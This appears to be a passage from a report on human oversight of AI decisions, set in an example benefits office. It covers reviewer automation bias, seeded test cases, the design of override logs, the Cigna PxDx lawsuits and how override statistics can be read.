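In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, some participants made the opposite mistake. The AI was right on nine of the ten recordings, so a participant who always agreed with it would have scored 90%, and anyone who scored lower must have rejected at least one correct recommendation. The average score was 81%.

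These figures allow a rough estimate of the rate of mistaken overrides. Let m be the average number of mistaken overrides per participant and c the average number of errors caught. Then 9 − m + c = 8.1, so m = 0.9 + c. There was only one error to catch, so c is between 0 and 1 and m is between 0.9 and 1.9. Participants therefore overrode roughly 10% to 20% of the correct recommendations. At the lower rate, reviewers in the benefits office would make about 960 mistaken overrides a month, more than twice the number of errors they are meant to find. Payslips are easier to read than heart murmurs, so the office should do better, but it can't assume that mistaken overrides are rare.

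Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 physicians access to a language model and left the others with their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Some of the doctors may never have asked the question that would have produced the better answer, so these scores don't measure how often doctors overrode the model.

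Simple arithmetic explains why a competent person who trusts her own judgement can make a good system worse. Suppose a reviewer working alone would decide 80% of claims correctly, the system decides 96% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in two situations:

- The reviewer is right and the system is wrong in 0.80 × 0.04 = 3.2% of claims.
- The reviewer is wrong and the system is right in 0.20 × 0.96 = 19.2% of claims.

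So the system is right in about six out of seven disagreements. A reviewer who always insists on her own answer lowers the accuracy of the final decisions from 96% to 80%, while feeling sure of herself. But the system is wrong in 14% of disagreements, compared with 4% of all claims. Disagreement is therefore a better reason to ask a specialist to look at the claim than to override the system. With the costs the office assumed earlier for refusals, a 14% chance of error falls within the range where she should escalate.

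### A wrong mark with the answers beside it

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) examined missed errors in a task with almost none of the difficulty of interpreting heart sounds or making diagnoses. The study showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled as correct or incorrect, and a recommended mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8, and the others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2. The study randomly attributed the recommended mark to a colleague or an AI grading system, and each teacher then gave their own mark.

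A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. When the recommendation was too harsh and labelled as a "colleague's", the teachers' marks were still about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average. With the AI label, that distance was 0.3 points (22%) greater after adjustment. When the recommendation was too generous, the distance was 1.8 to 1.9 points under either label, with no significant difference between the two labels.

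Every recommended mark in this experiment was wrong, so it can't show whether teachers override correct ones. Labelling an unfairly low mark as AI-generated made teachers correct it less. The larger effect had nothing to do with AI, since teachers left close to half of the error in place even when they believed a colleague had made it. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means that people start from the first number they see and adjust too little. Some teachers may also have had their own views about what four correct answers deserve, but the AI effect persisted when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

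It is less clear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to how able teachers thought the AI was, which the researchers asked about after the grading. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated human graders as more able in both situations. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the ranges for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers. This gives employers some reason to be wary of assigning review work to the people most confident with technology.

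### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One possible remedy for anchoring is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. In the heart-sound experiment, half of the participants listened to the sound, recorded a classification and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. The others saw the recommendation before they heard the sound.

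Judging before seeing the AI's answer didn't help reviewers catch more errors. In the last block, reviewers who judged first caught 52% of the errors, while those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%. With 24 people in each group and wide variation between them, a gap of that size in a single block could be chance. The result is therefore better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it did harm.

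A drop in participants' confidence may explain the failure. In the group that judged first, accuracy before seeing the recommendation stayed about the same across all four blocks, but confidence in those first answers fell, and it fell faster than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a system they believed to be 96% accurate came to doubt themselves before they doubted the system. This was reasonable given what they had been led to believe, because in the arithmetic above, someone who disagrees with a very accurate system is usually the one who is wrong.

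The result seems to conflict with Berger and colleagues' simulations, in which people who never saw the AI's decision did better than people who received it as advice. The reason may be that in the heart-sound experiment the same person settled any disagreement with the AI, and could give up a correct answer without anyone noticing, while Berger and colleagues' method had a second person settle it. A benefits office that asks reviewers to judge first would therefore do well to record the first answer and send disagreements to a specialist. This is an inference, because no experiment has directly compared the two arrangements.

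Judging first also takes longer. It may still be worth doing for some claims because it could keep reviewers in practice, a benefit Schlicker and colleagues mention but did not measure.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

In live work, the benefits reviewer sees one wrong recommendation in 25. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists, American airport screeners, and drivers watching for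 hazards.

This is serious for medical screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate of breast cancer among women screened in North America at three or four in a thousand. No comparable experiment seems to have used written case files, so the size of the effect in a benefits office is unknown.

Some of the effect is reasonable, because a faint clue is more often a false alarm when errors are rare. But people also stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes eye-tracking studies in which radiologists had not looked at the area around more than a third of the cancers they missed. A reviewer who has just read forty sound refusals may similarly approve the forty-first without opening the payslips.

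Researchers have had little success reducing the effect. Giving people feedback on where they had looked didn't improve their performance. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only one increased detection, and it also produced more false alarms. It interrupted ordinary work with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback.

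The benefits office can copy this with a short set of practice claims at the start of a shift, as long as it watches for a rise in mistaken overrides. Its criteria sheet already helps by requiring reviewers to compare the income with the payslips in every refusal, which ensures a minimum of checking even when an error seems unlikely. False feedback was effective in the 2025 laboratory experiment on motivation, but it would be a poor idea in an office because reviewers who discover that their employer invents mistakes for them will stop believing the true reports.

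The low-prevalence effect also means that improving the AI system can make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Suppose the vendor halves the number of errors from 400 to 200 a month, and reviewers then miss 40% of them instead of 30%. Missed errors fall from 120 to 80, so claimants are better off, but the office pays as much as before for a review that catches 120 errors instead of 280.

### Caseload, blame and lost skill

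Training doesn't help if reviewers have no time to apply it. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes and an office receives 10,000 claims a month. Checking them all takes about 833 hours, or between five and six full-time reviewers working 150 hours each. If the office employs only four, they have 3.6 minutes per claim and must skip part of the check, usually whatever their manager is least likely to notice they skipped, such as opening the second payslip.

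The three experiments above probably understate this problem, because none had people work through a month's backlog. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, mentions an eight-month study at an American technology company where generative AI raised productivity, but researchers also found fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions. According to an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the usual time pressure on clinicians will probably make automation bias worse.

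A caseload limit deals with this directly. The office can set the limit by timing a few careful reviewers on a mixture of claims. If it can't afford enough reviewers, reading a chosen subset properly is likely to catch more errors than skimming everything, provided the routing rule picks the right claims. Rotating people between review and other tasks is a common and plausible response to fatigue, but none of these studies tested it. An office could test it by comparing how reviewers do on seeded cases in the first and last hours of a shift.

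Fear of blame can make reviewers too ready to accept outputs or too ready to override them. A reviewer who overrides a correct refusal is solely responsible for the mistake, but she shares responsibility with the system if she accepts a wrong one, so a cautious reviewer has a reason to agree. However, an organisation may hold the last person to handle a decision responsible for everything. In a 2019 paper quoted in the column, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer who expects to be in that position may override or escalate anything that looks unusual. Managers can reduce both pressures by judging reviewers on a random sample of their decisions that includes acceptances as well as overrides. The experiments did not measure fear of blame, so it is uncertain how much it contributes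 to reviewers' errors.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 observational study that raised this concern about doctors who use AI during colonoscopies. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to keep their skills, much as the benefits office hides the recommendation on some claims.

The heart-sound experiment suggests that people can lose confidence before they lose skill, since participants came to trust their own answers less even though those answers remained as accurate as before. The office should therefore show each reviewer her score on the claims where the system's recommendation was hidden from her. A reviewer who knows she was right on 18 of her last 20 such claims will find it easier to keep her answer when the system disagrees.

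### A second reviewer

Many organisations respond to missed errors by adding another reviewer. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to the same column. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately.

It matters that the two reviewers work separately, because in the rare-target experiments two people searching together did no better than one. A second reviewer who decides independently has a real chance of finding what the first missed, but the gain is smaller than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, because some errors are hidden from both. Suppose 100 of the 400 errors in the benefits office are impossible to find from the file, because the relevant fact came up only in a phone call. Each reviewer misses those 100 and a fifth of the other 300, which makes 160, or 40%.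 Both reviewers miss the 100 hidden errors and about 12 of the others, or 112 in total. Multiplying the miss rates (40% × 40% = 16%) would give only 64.

Even this is optimistic, because both reviewers see the same recommendation and may be misled in the same way. A second reviewer also adds mistaken overrides. If each reviewer wrongly overrides 5% of the 9,600 correct recommendations, 480 are overridden with one reviewer and 936 with two, if either can override. Sending disagreements to a specialist avoids most of these mistakes. The second reviewer's time is most useful on the claims where errors do the most harm.

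### Covert tests at airports

Airport security has the best-developed method for testing people on rare errors during live work. An officer checks X-ray images of passengers' bags and decides within seconds whether each bag is harmless. Real weapons are so rare that she might work for years without seeing one, and her employer would not know whether she could recognise it.

Threat image projection (TIP) software occasionally takes an X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item from a library and inserts it into the image of a real passenger's bag. The officer doesn't know which images have been altered. After she makes her decision, the software reveals the inserted item and records whether she found it. She can then examine the bag without it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that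 many countries require TIP by regulation. TIP gives officers more threats to find and helps airports identify officers who miss too many.

There is good reason to test trained reviewers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners and 30% for radiologists. These are upper figures, not typical performance, but an airport that doesn't test its screeners can't tell how close its own miss rate is to them.

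The main weakness of TIP is that its weapons are artificial. The software may leave visible traces where it merges two images, or place an object where it could not physically be. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to rate a representative sample of TIP images, the screeners found such faults in 24% of them. These faults can reveal that an image is a test. Suppose an officer finds every weapon in the faulty images and 70% of those in the rest. Her score will be 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.70, or 77%, although she would find only 70% of realistic weapons.

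It is also unclear how much covert tests improve detection rather than just measure it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its full title that experimentally inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over double screening. An organisation that can afford two independent readers may therefore detect few additional errors by adding test cases, though it would still learn how well each reader performs.

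The benefits office could run a similar test with seeded cases in the live queue, but it has to be more careful than an airport, where the fictional gun disappears from the screen and the passenger collects her bag. A false refusal of a real claim could be sent to a family, which is why the Spanish agency would keep deliberate errors out of live use. The office should use closed claims with new names, or invented claimants, and its software must stop the decision before anyone pays or writes to them. The files also have to look ordinary, because reviewers will soon recognise the test claimants if none of them has any earlier correspondence.

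The number of seeded cases needed depends on their purpose. If a reviewer handles 2,500 claims a month and 100 of the recommendations are wrong, adding 50 seeded errors would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 4% to about 6%. That is enough to learn something about her performance but probably too little to change how she searches. Raising the share to 10% would require 167 seeded errors and almost 7% more of her time, and might teach her to expect errors that aren't there. This risk is more serious than in airport screening, where a false alarm usually leads only to a second bag search, because a mistaken override may change a family's income.

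The ICO's toolkit makes a less developed suggestion, "mystery shopping exercises" in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. The brief wording seems to describe a test of whether she keeps to a sound judgement under pressure, whereas TIP tests whether an officer notices the problem. Both abilities matter, and the heart-sound experiment suggests that people can give up a correct answer after finding it. But the ICO doesn't say how many tests to run, what counts as a pass or how to give feedback. An office that tries these exercises should tell reviewers beforehand that they will take place, but not when, and should explain each one afterwards. Otherwise reviewers may start to treat genuine new evidence as a trick.

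### When the reviewer can't see the error

Training can help most when reviewers have the evidence but don't use it. The Greek teachers are the clearest example, since they only had to count the correct answers. Practice with failures, a required calculation and a manager who supports honest disagreement could all help such reviewers.

A reviewer who lacks the evidence to judge an output needs more information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial by the group that tested the doctors in Pakistan, examined the effect of providing it. The 72 physicians, who had also received AI training, diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber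 or red light. The researchers derived the rating from three language models of different families.

Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. Both groups had been trained, so the gain came from the extra information rather than the training. The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the benchmark figure and how much from the lights, and the lights will mislead people whenever all the models share a mistake.

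More information from the faulty system may not help. In another study, reported by AuntMinnieEurope, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they received predictions from a systematically biased model. When the model also gave explanations, their accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Explanations show how a system reached its answer, but reviewers often need information the system didn't have.

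A single reviewer, however well trained, is also very unlikely to notice a gradual decline in the system's performance, because she sees only a few cases at a time and seldom learns the right answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect the decline, since they can monitor many cases together.

In the benefits office, perfect training could at most help the reviewer catch the 60 errors she misses even though the evidence is in the file. It would not help with the 100 that depend on a phone call she never heard about. To catch those, the office has to add notes of the call to the file or have someone ring the claimant before a refusal takes effect.

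## What should an override log record?

Suppose a benefits office refuses a claim in October and the claimant appeals in March. The appeals officer has to find out what the system recommended, which documents the reviewer saw, what she decided and why, and which criterion she applied. If the refusal was wrong, the officer also needs to know whether anyone has fixed the fault that caused it.

By March the vendor may have updated the model, and the office may have rewritten its criteria sheet. Running the claim again would only show what the current system recommends. Knight argues in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* that most US health insurers can prove that somebody looked at a past decision, but far fewer can show the data, rules and recommendation as they stood at the time. The article comes from a vendor, CureIS Healthcare, and gives no figures for this. But any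 office that updates its software has this problem, so the log has to store the details of each decision when the reviewer makes it.

### The fields

The example record in the table is for the woman who separated from her husband halfway through the month.

| Field | Use | Example record |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | Links the record to the claim file and any appeal | C-58213 |
| Reviewer code | Finds all the decisions of a reviewer who misunderstood a rule | R-07 |
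| Times | Put the steps in order | Recommendation 6 October, 09:12. Opened 10:43, decided 10:51 |
| Routing reason | Explains why a person saw this case | Office reviews every claim |
| Model and criteria versions | Show which system and which instructions applied | Model 4.2, criteria sheet of 1 September |
| AI output and stated confidence | Preserve the recommendation as it was | Refuse, 94%. Household income €2,750, limit €1,500 |
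| Evidence displayed and opened | Separates missing evidence from evidence the reviewer ignored | Displayed: summary and four documents. Opened: payslip, separation statement |
| First judgement, if taken | Shows whether the AI's answer changed her mind | Grant |
| Criterion applied | Shows which instruction she followed | Escalate refusals with a change of household |
| Reviewer's decision | Shows what she did herself | Escalate |
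| Reason code | Lets analysts count similar cases | Household changed during month |
| Free text | Lets a colleague check the reason | "Separated on 14 September. System added husband's wage of €1,850. Her own wage is €900." |
| Active time | Helps to spot cases that nobody could have checked | 6 minutes 20 seconds |
| Escalation | Shows who answered and on what ground | Specialist S-02: "The household on the last day of the month counts." |
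| Final decision | Shows what the claimant received | Grant, 7 October. Overrides the refusal |
| Later outcome | Shows whether the decision was right | Random audit on 3 December confirmed the grant |
| Corrective action | Links the case to a repair | Fault report 118. Model 4.3 asks for the date of separation |

The software can fill in most of this by itself. The reviewer supplies her judgements, a code and a couple of sentences.

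The record has separate fields for the reviewer's decision and the final one because she escalated the claim and the specialist made the override. With a single field, an analyst would either credit her with the specialist's decision or have no record of what she did. The analyst could also use the evidence field to identify errors that the reviewer couldn't have found, such as those that took a phone call to discover.

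The outcome field should stay empty until an appeal or audit settles the matter. The office shouldn't count a claimant's silence as confirmation.

### Recording agreements

A log that records only overrides has the same gap as the problem reports in the hiring example. If it has 300 entries for October's 10,000 claims, nobody can tell whether reviewers checked the other 9,700. A reviewer who misses an error agrees with the AI, so the log has no entry for that decision. If an appeal later reveals that a reviewer accepted a wrong refusal, the office would have no record of the review to examine.

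Writing a reason for each of the 9,700 monthly agreements, at 20 seconds each, would take about 54 hours, more than a third of a full-time reviewer's time. It would be quicker to ask for one fact from the file. For each refusal, the reviewer could type in the income from the payslips before seeing the system's figure, as she did in training. This takes a few seconds, and the software can immediately compare the two numbers.

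The income figure the reviewer types is much better evidence of review than a click on "approve", which can be made without reading anything. It is harder to type the right income without looking at the payslip, although the reviewer could still overlook something else in the file. Viewing times and records of opened files can also mislead. A claim may have been open for 12 minutes because the reviewer took a coffee break, while 20 seconds may be plenty if the claimant forgot to sign the form. A reviewer can also open a payslip without reading it.

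### The Cigna case

The best-known dispute over what such records prove concerns Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. For some tests and treatments, Cigna used a process called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), which checked the procedure on each bill against a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted for it. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, called a medical director, who could sign the denial.

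*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a ProPublica investigation with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal company records. At that rate, all the denials together took about 100 hours. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials at a time took ten seconds.

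Even without timing data, the number of denials can show how little time a reviewer had for each claim. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to a Cigna scorecard. If she had spent 320 hours in those two months only on these claims, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the scorecard's figures were total denials, and the company did not answer detailed questions about them.

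In 2023 Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was incorrect, and that the process existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care.

Cigna replied more fully in court after patients sued. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other figure. It said that medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

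The two sides therefore disagree partly about what the doctors looked at and partly about what counts as a review. A log of the documents each doctor opened could settle most of the first question but not the second, because Cigna's own description of the process doesn't include opening the patient's medical records.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) addressed the second question, at a stage when the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. Under the plans, a medical director had to decide whether care was necessary. The judge found that this requirement isn't met if an algorithm decides and a medical director only "pushes the button". He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, but let some patients proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to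 plan members and violated California's unfair competition law.

Three of the six patients lost the right to challenge PxDx because of a gap in the records. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx but had no evidence, so the judge accepted that PxDx had not handled their claims. Patients can't see which process denied a claim, which is a good reason for the log to record why the claim was routed to that process and for the decision letter to mention it.

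The 1.2-second figure has not yet been tested at trial. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the two sides said that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that one last company witness would testify in mid-October. They asked the court to let the patients file their request to represent a wider class by 29 October 2026, with the final brief on that request due in March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action in Connecticut is sharing documents and witnesses with this one.

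### Reason codes and free text

Reason codes are quick to select and easy to count. Free text takes longer to write and much longer to analyse, but it can describe problems that nobody anticipated.

Hospitals have used reason codes for a long time. Prescribing software may warn a doctor that a new drug interacts with one the patient already takes, and it often asks her for a reason before she can dismiss the warning. She is busy treating the patient, so she may pick whichever reason clears the screen fastest. "Benefit outweighs risk" fits almost any prescription, so recording it adds little information. "Patient has taken both drugs before" is more informative, but it may be false. "Will monitor" is a promise that someone can verify only by checking later, perhaps after a week, whether the patient had a follow-up blood test.

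A hospital can measure how common these problems are by having a pharmacist compare a random sample of reasons with the patients' charts. Suppose she reviews 200 dismissed warnings and finds that 90 of the reasons are too vague to check and another 22 are contradicted by the chart. That leaves 88 reasons, or 44%, that are reliable enough to use, but a report that only counted codes would have used all 200.

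One of the denials in ProPublica's report shows the value of a specific reason. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, because it was not "medically necessary", which gave him little to argue with. When he appealed, a second medical director explained that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Van Terheyden could see the flaw in that reason, since he needed the test to find out whether he had a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided it had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

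The benefits office can apply the same lesson when it designs its own codes:

- Each code should name something that a colleague can check in the file, such as "wage counted twice".
- The codes should distinguish a system that misread a document from one that never had the document. Both can lead to an override, but only the misreading is a fault in how the system reads.
- The list should be short, with no code selected in advance. The software can show only the codes that fit the type of claim.
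- Reviewers need an honest way out, such as "other" or "my judgement of the evidence", with a sentence of explanation. Without one, they have to choose a code they know is false.
- The reviewer should give the reason when she decides. By the end of the day she may be reconstructing it.

The log should record both a code and a written reason for each override. An analyst can use the code to find every claim with a changed household, then read the written reasons to learn what happened in each. If reviewers often choose "other" and write the same reason, the office should add a code for it. The office can test a new list of codes by having two people assign codes to the same 100 written reasons, as in the double review it used for the criteria sheet.

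### Keeping the log intact

An append-only log lets people add entries but never change or delete old ones. This protects the record after something goes wrong, when a reviewer who hears about an appeal may want to add an explanation to an old entry, or a manager may want to remove an embarrassing one. If reviewer R-07 selected the wrong code on 6 October and adds a correction on 8 October, both entries stay visible. People also add audit results and repairs as new entries linked to the same case.

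Software can make tampering easier to detect by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later alters an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint from that entry onward, so the office should send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor each evening.

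Fingerprints can't reveal an entry that nobody made, so each month the office should also compare the number of recommendations the system made with the number of cases in the log. If the system made 10,000 recommendations and the log has only 9,940 cases, somebody needs to find the other 60.

Deciding how long to keep records is harder. Disputes can arise long after the AI Act's six-month minimum for event logs has passed. One patient in the Cigna case sued in July 2023 over a claim that Cigna said it had denied in February 2018. But old records about people's income and families can do harm if they leak. An office whose claimants have a year to appeal might keep identifiable records for two years, and longer only for cases in dispute.

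### Claimants' and reviewers' data

A stranger could learn from the sample record when a woman's marriage broke down. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, explains that UK data protection law broadly covers any recorded information about an identifiable living person. In the public sector, this applies however the record is kept. Even a log that contains only a case number needs the same care as the claim file, because the office can match that number to a name.

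Much of the risk comes from free text. A reviewer can write "medical letter of 2 September supports the exemption" and leave the diagnosis in the letter. The log can point to documents instead of copying them. The vendor usually needs to know the model version, the output and the type of error, but not who the claimant was. If the office keeps names and free text in a separate table, with only a fingerprint of the text in the main log, it can delete the names and text later without breaking the chain.

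Deleting too much would also be a mistake. Shoosmiths report that an Austrian court counted record keeping as one of the controls that weighed against treating a decision as solely automated. Another was training advisers to make independent assessments.

The reviewer is identifiable too. The log shows when she started work, how long she spent on each claim and how often she disagreed with the system. There are legitimate reasons to know who made a decision. For instance, the ICO gives "one rogue human reviewer" as a reason to re-review decisions, and finding that person's cases requires a reviewer code. But team leaders don't need to see everyone's times each morning for this purpose.

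ProPublica reported that Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. The report doesn't show whether the scorecard changed how the doctors worked, but a reviewer who receives one will reasonably conclude that her employer wants speed. The benefits office could let each reviewer see her own figures, give managers only team totals, and open an individual's records only for a stated reason, such as a series of complaints. Reviewers should know these rules before logging starts.

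### How punishment changes the entries

If a manager reprimands reviewers for overriding the system, they can agree with it more often. Some will find ways to help the claimant without recording an override. For example, a reviewer who sees that the system counted a wage twice could delete the duplicate payslip and run the claim again. If the system then recommends a grant and she accepts it, the claimant receives the right answer, but the log contains an agreement and the vendor never learns about the fault. The office can prevent this by logging every rerun and keeping the first recommendation.

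A reviewer who is punished for missing errors can protect herself by escalating more, leaving files open longer, or pasting the same careful-sounding sentence into every record. The log then appears to show thorough work.

Reason codes are just as easy to distort. Suppose reviewers make 100 overrides in a month, 40 because the system misread a document and 60 on their own judgement of the evidence. The team leader questions everyone who selects "my judgement", so reviewers start to record half of the judgement overrides as misread documents. The log now shows 70 misreadings, and the vendor's engineers spend weeks investigating the 30 false entries.

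These examples are predictions based on people's incentives, since neither the Cigna documents nor the guidance measured how punishment changes what reviewers write. The office can't promise reviewers complete immunity, because claimants need protection from reviewers who approve files without opening them. But it can handle honest mistakes through training and reserve discipline for false entries or persistent neglect. Someone should check the claim files before accusing a reviewer, since a short review time or an odd code may have an innocent explanation.

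## What can override data show about a system and its reviewers?

The override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers override, is the easiest figure to take from an override log, but it is also easy to misread. Suppose two teams in the benefits office each review 10,000 recommendations, of which 400 are wrong, and each team overrides 296 recommendations.

| | Team A | Team B | No review |
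|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 200 | 80 | 0 |
| Mistaken overrides | 96 | 216 | 0 |
| Override rate | 2.96% | 2.96% | 0% |
| Override precision | 68% | 27% | – |
| Wrong decisions left at the end | 296 | 536 | 400 |

Override precision is the share of overrides in which the AI's output was wrong. About two in three of Team A's overrides correct an error. Nearly three in four of Team B's replace a right answer with a wrong one, so Team B leaves the office with more wrong decisions than it would have with no reviewers.

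Team B may still be worth keeping, though a manager who sees only the override rate couldn't tell. If a missed error does nine times as much harm as a mistaken override, as the office assumed when it set its thresholds, the harm comes to 1,896 for Team A, 3,096 for Team B and 3,600 without review. Team B does more good than harm if a missed error is at least 2.7 times as bad as a mistaken override.

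The override rate can also change when the system and the reviewers' skill stay the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that American judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Soon afterwards they returned to their usual decisions, and the rate of misconduct by released defendants had hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. So if an office adds the words "recommend refusal" to a screen that used to show only a score, reviewers may agree more often with the same predictions.

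### Separating the two teams

The easiest way to tell the teams apart is to check their overrides, because there are so few. If a specialist reworks 100 randomly chosen overrides from each team, she will typically find that about 68 of Team A's and about 27 of Team B's were right. The 95% intervals, which give the range of true values reasonably consistent with each sample, are about 58% to 76% for Team A and 19% to 36% for Team B, so they are far from overlapping.

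However, precision doesn't measure how many errors reviewers miss. A reviewer who overrides one obvious mistake a month and approves everything else has a precision of 100%. To find missed errors, the office has to check the recommendations that reviewers accepted.

Finding out which team misses more errors is much harder. Each team accepted 9,704 recommendations, of which 200 (2.1%) were wrong in Team A and 320 (3.3%) in Team B. A random audit of 500 from each team might find 10 errors in Team A's and 16 in Team B's. The 95% confidence intervals for the error rates would then be about 1.1% to 3.6% and 2.0% to 5.1%, so the office couldn't tell from this audit which team misses more. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need to audit about 2,700 accepted recommendations from each team. At five minutes each, that would take about 450 hours, or a month's work for three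 people.

Seeded cases need far less time because every seeded error tests the reviewer, whereas about 97% of the audited acceptances turn out to be correct. If each team receives 100 seeded errors, Team A should catch about 50 and Team B about 20. The intervals for these catch rates, 40% to 60% and 13% to 29%, do not overlap.

Together, the two kinds of data also give an estimate of how often the AI system is wrong. Team A's log and the audit of its overrides suggest that it caught about 200 real errors, and the seeded cases suggest that it catches about half of all errors, so there were probably about 400. Team B's figures give the same total, because it caught about 80 real errors at a catch rate of about 20%. Both estimates are rough. The range is about 330 to 500 using Team A's catch rate and 280 to 600 using Team B's, and uncertainty about precision would widen both ranges.

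All of this depends on seeded errors being about as hard to find as real ones. If the office seeds only double-counted wages, and Team B has just had a lesson on those, Team B might catch 90 out of 100 and still miss most of the errors in live claims. It would be better to copy seeded errors from those that audits and appeals have uncovered, in similar proportions. Even then, they will leave out the kinds of errors that nobody has found. The random audit is imprecise, but it doesn't have this bias, so it's worth running a small one every month and adding up the results.

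### When an override hides the answer

The calculations so far assume that a specialist can work out the right answer. She can for a benefits claim, because the claimant either earned less than €1,500 in September or didn't. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calls tasks with a knowable answer diagnostic and contrasts them with prognostic tasks, which involve predicting what will happen.

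Overrides are much harder to judge in prognostic tasks. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge detains him. If released, he might have returned to court or committed a burglary, but nobody can find out which because he is in jail. The same problem arises when a loan officer rejects an applicant whom the model would have accepted. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in the title of a 2017 paper. The "label" is the outcome an analyst needs, and the human decision selects which outcomes the analyst can observe.

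Using the available outcomes to estimate the missing ones can mislead, because the two groups of cases may differ. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with the same risk score, releases 80 and detains 20. Eight of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 10%. If the 20 in jail were just like the others, releasing everyone would also have led to a rate of 10%. But the judge may have noticed something that the algorithm missed. If half of the 20 would have committed misconduct, the rate would have been 18%, and her overrides were good ones. If none of them would have, it would have been 8%. Her records are consistent with both possibilities. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded information also leads to misleading evaluations of the algorithm.

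One partial remedy is to assign cases to reviewers at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so the outcomes of those whom lenient judges release give some idea of what would have happened if strict judges had released the people they detained. This fails for any type of case that everybody decides the same way. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, such cases never appear among those with known outcomes, and no statistical adjustment can make up for their absence.

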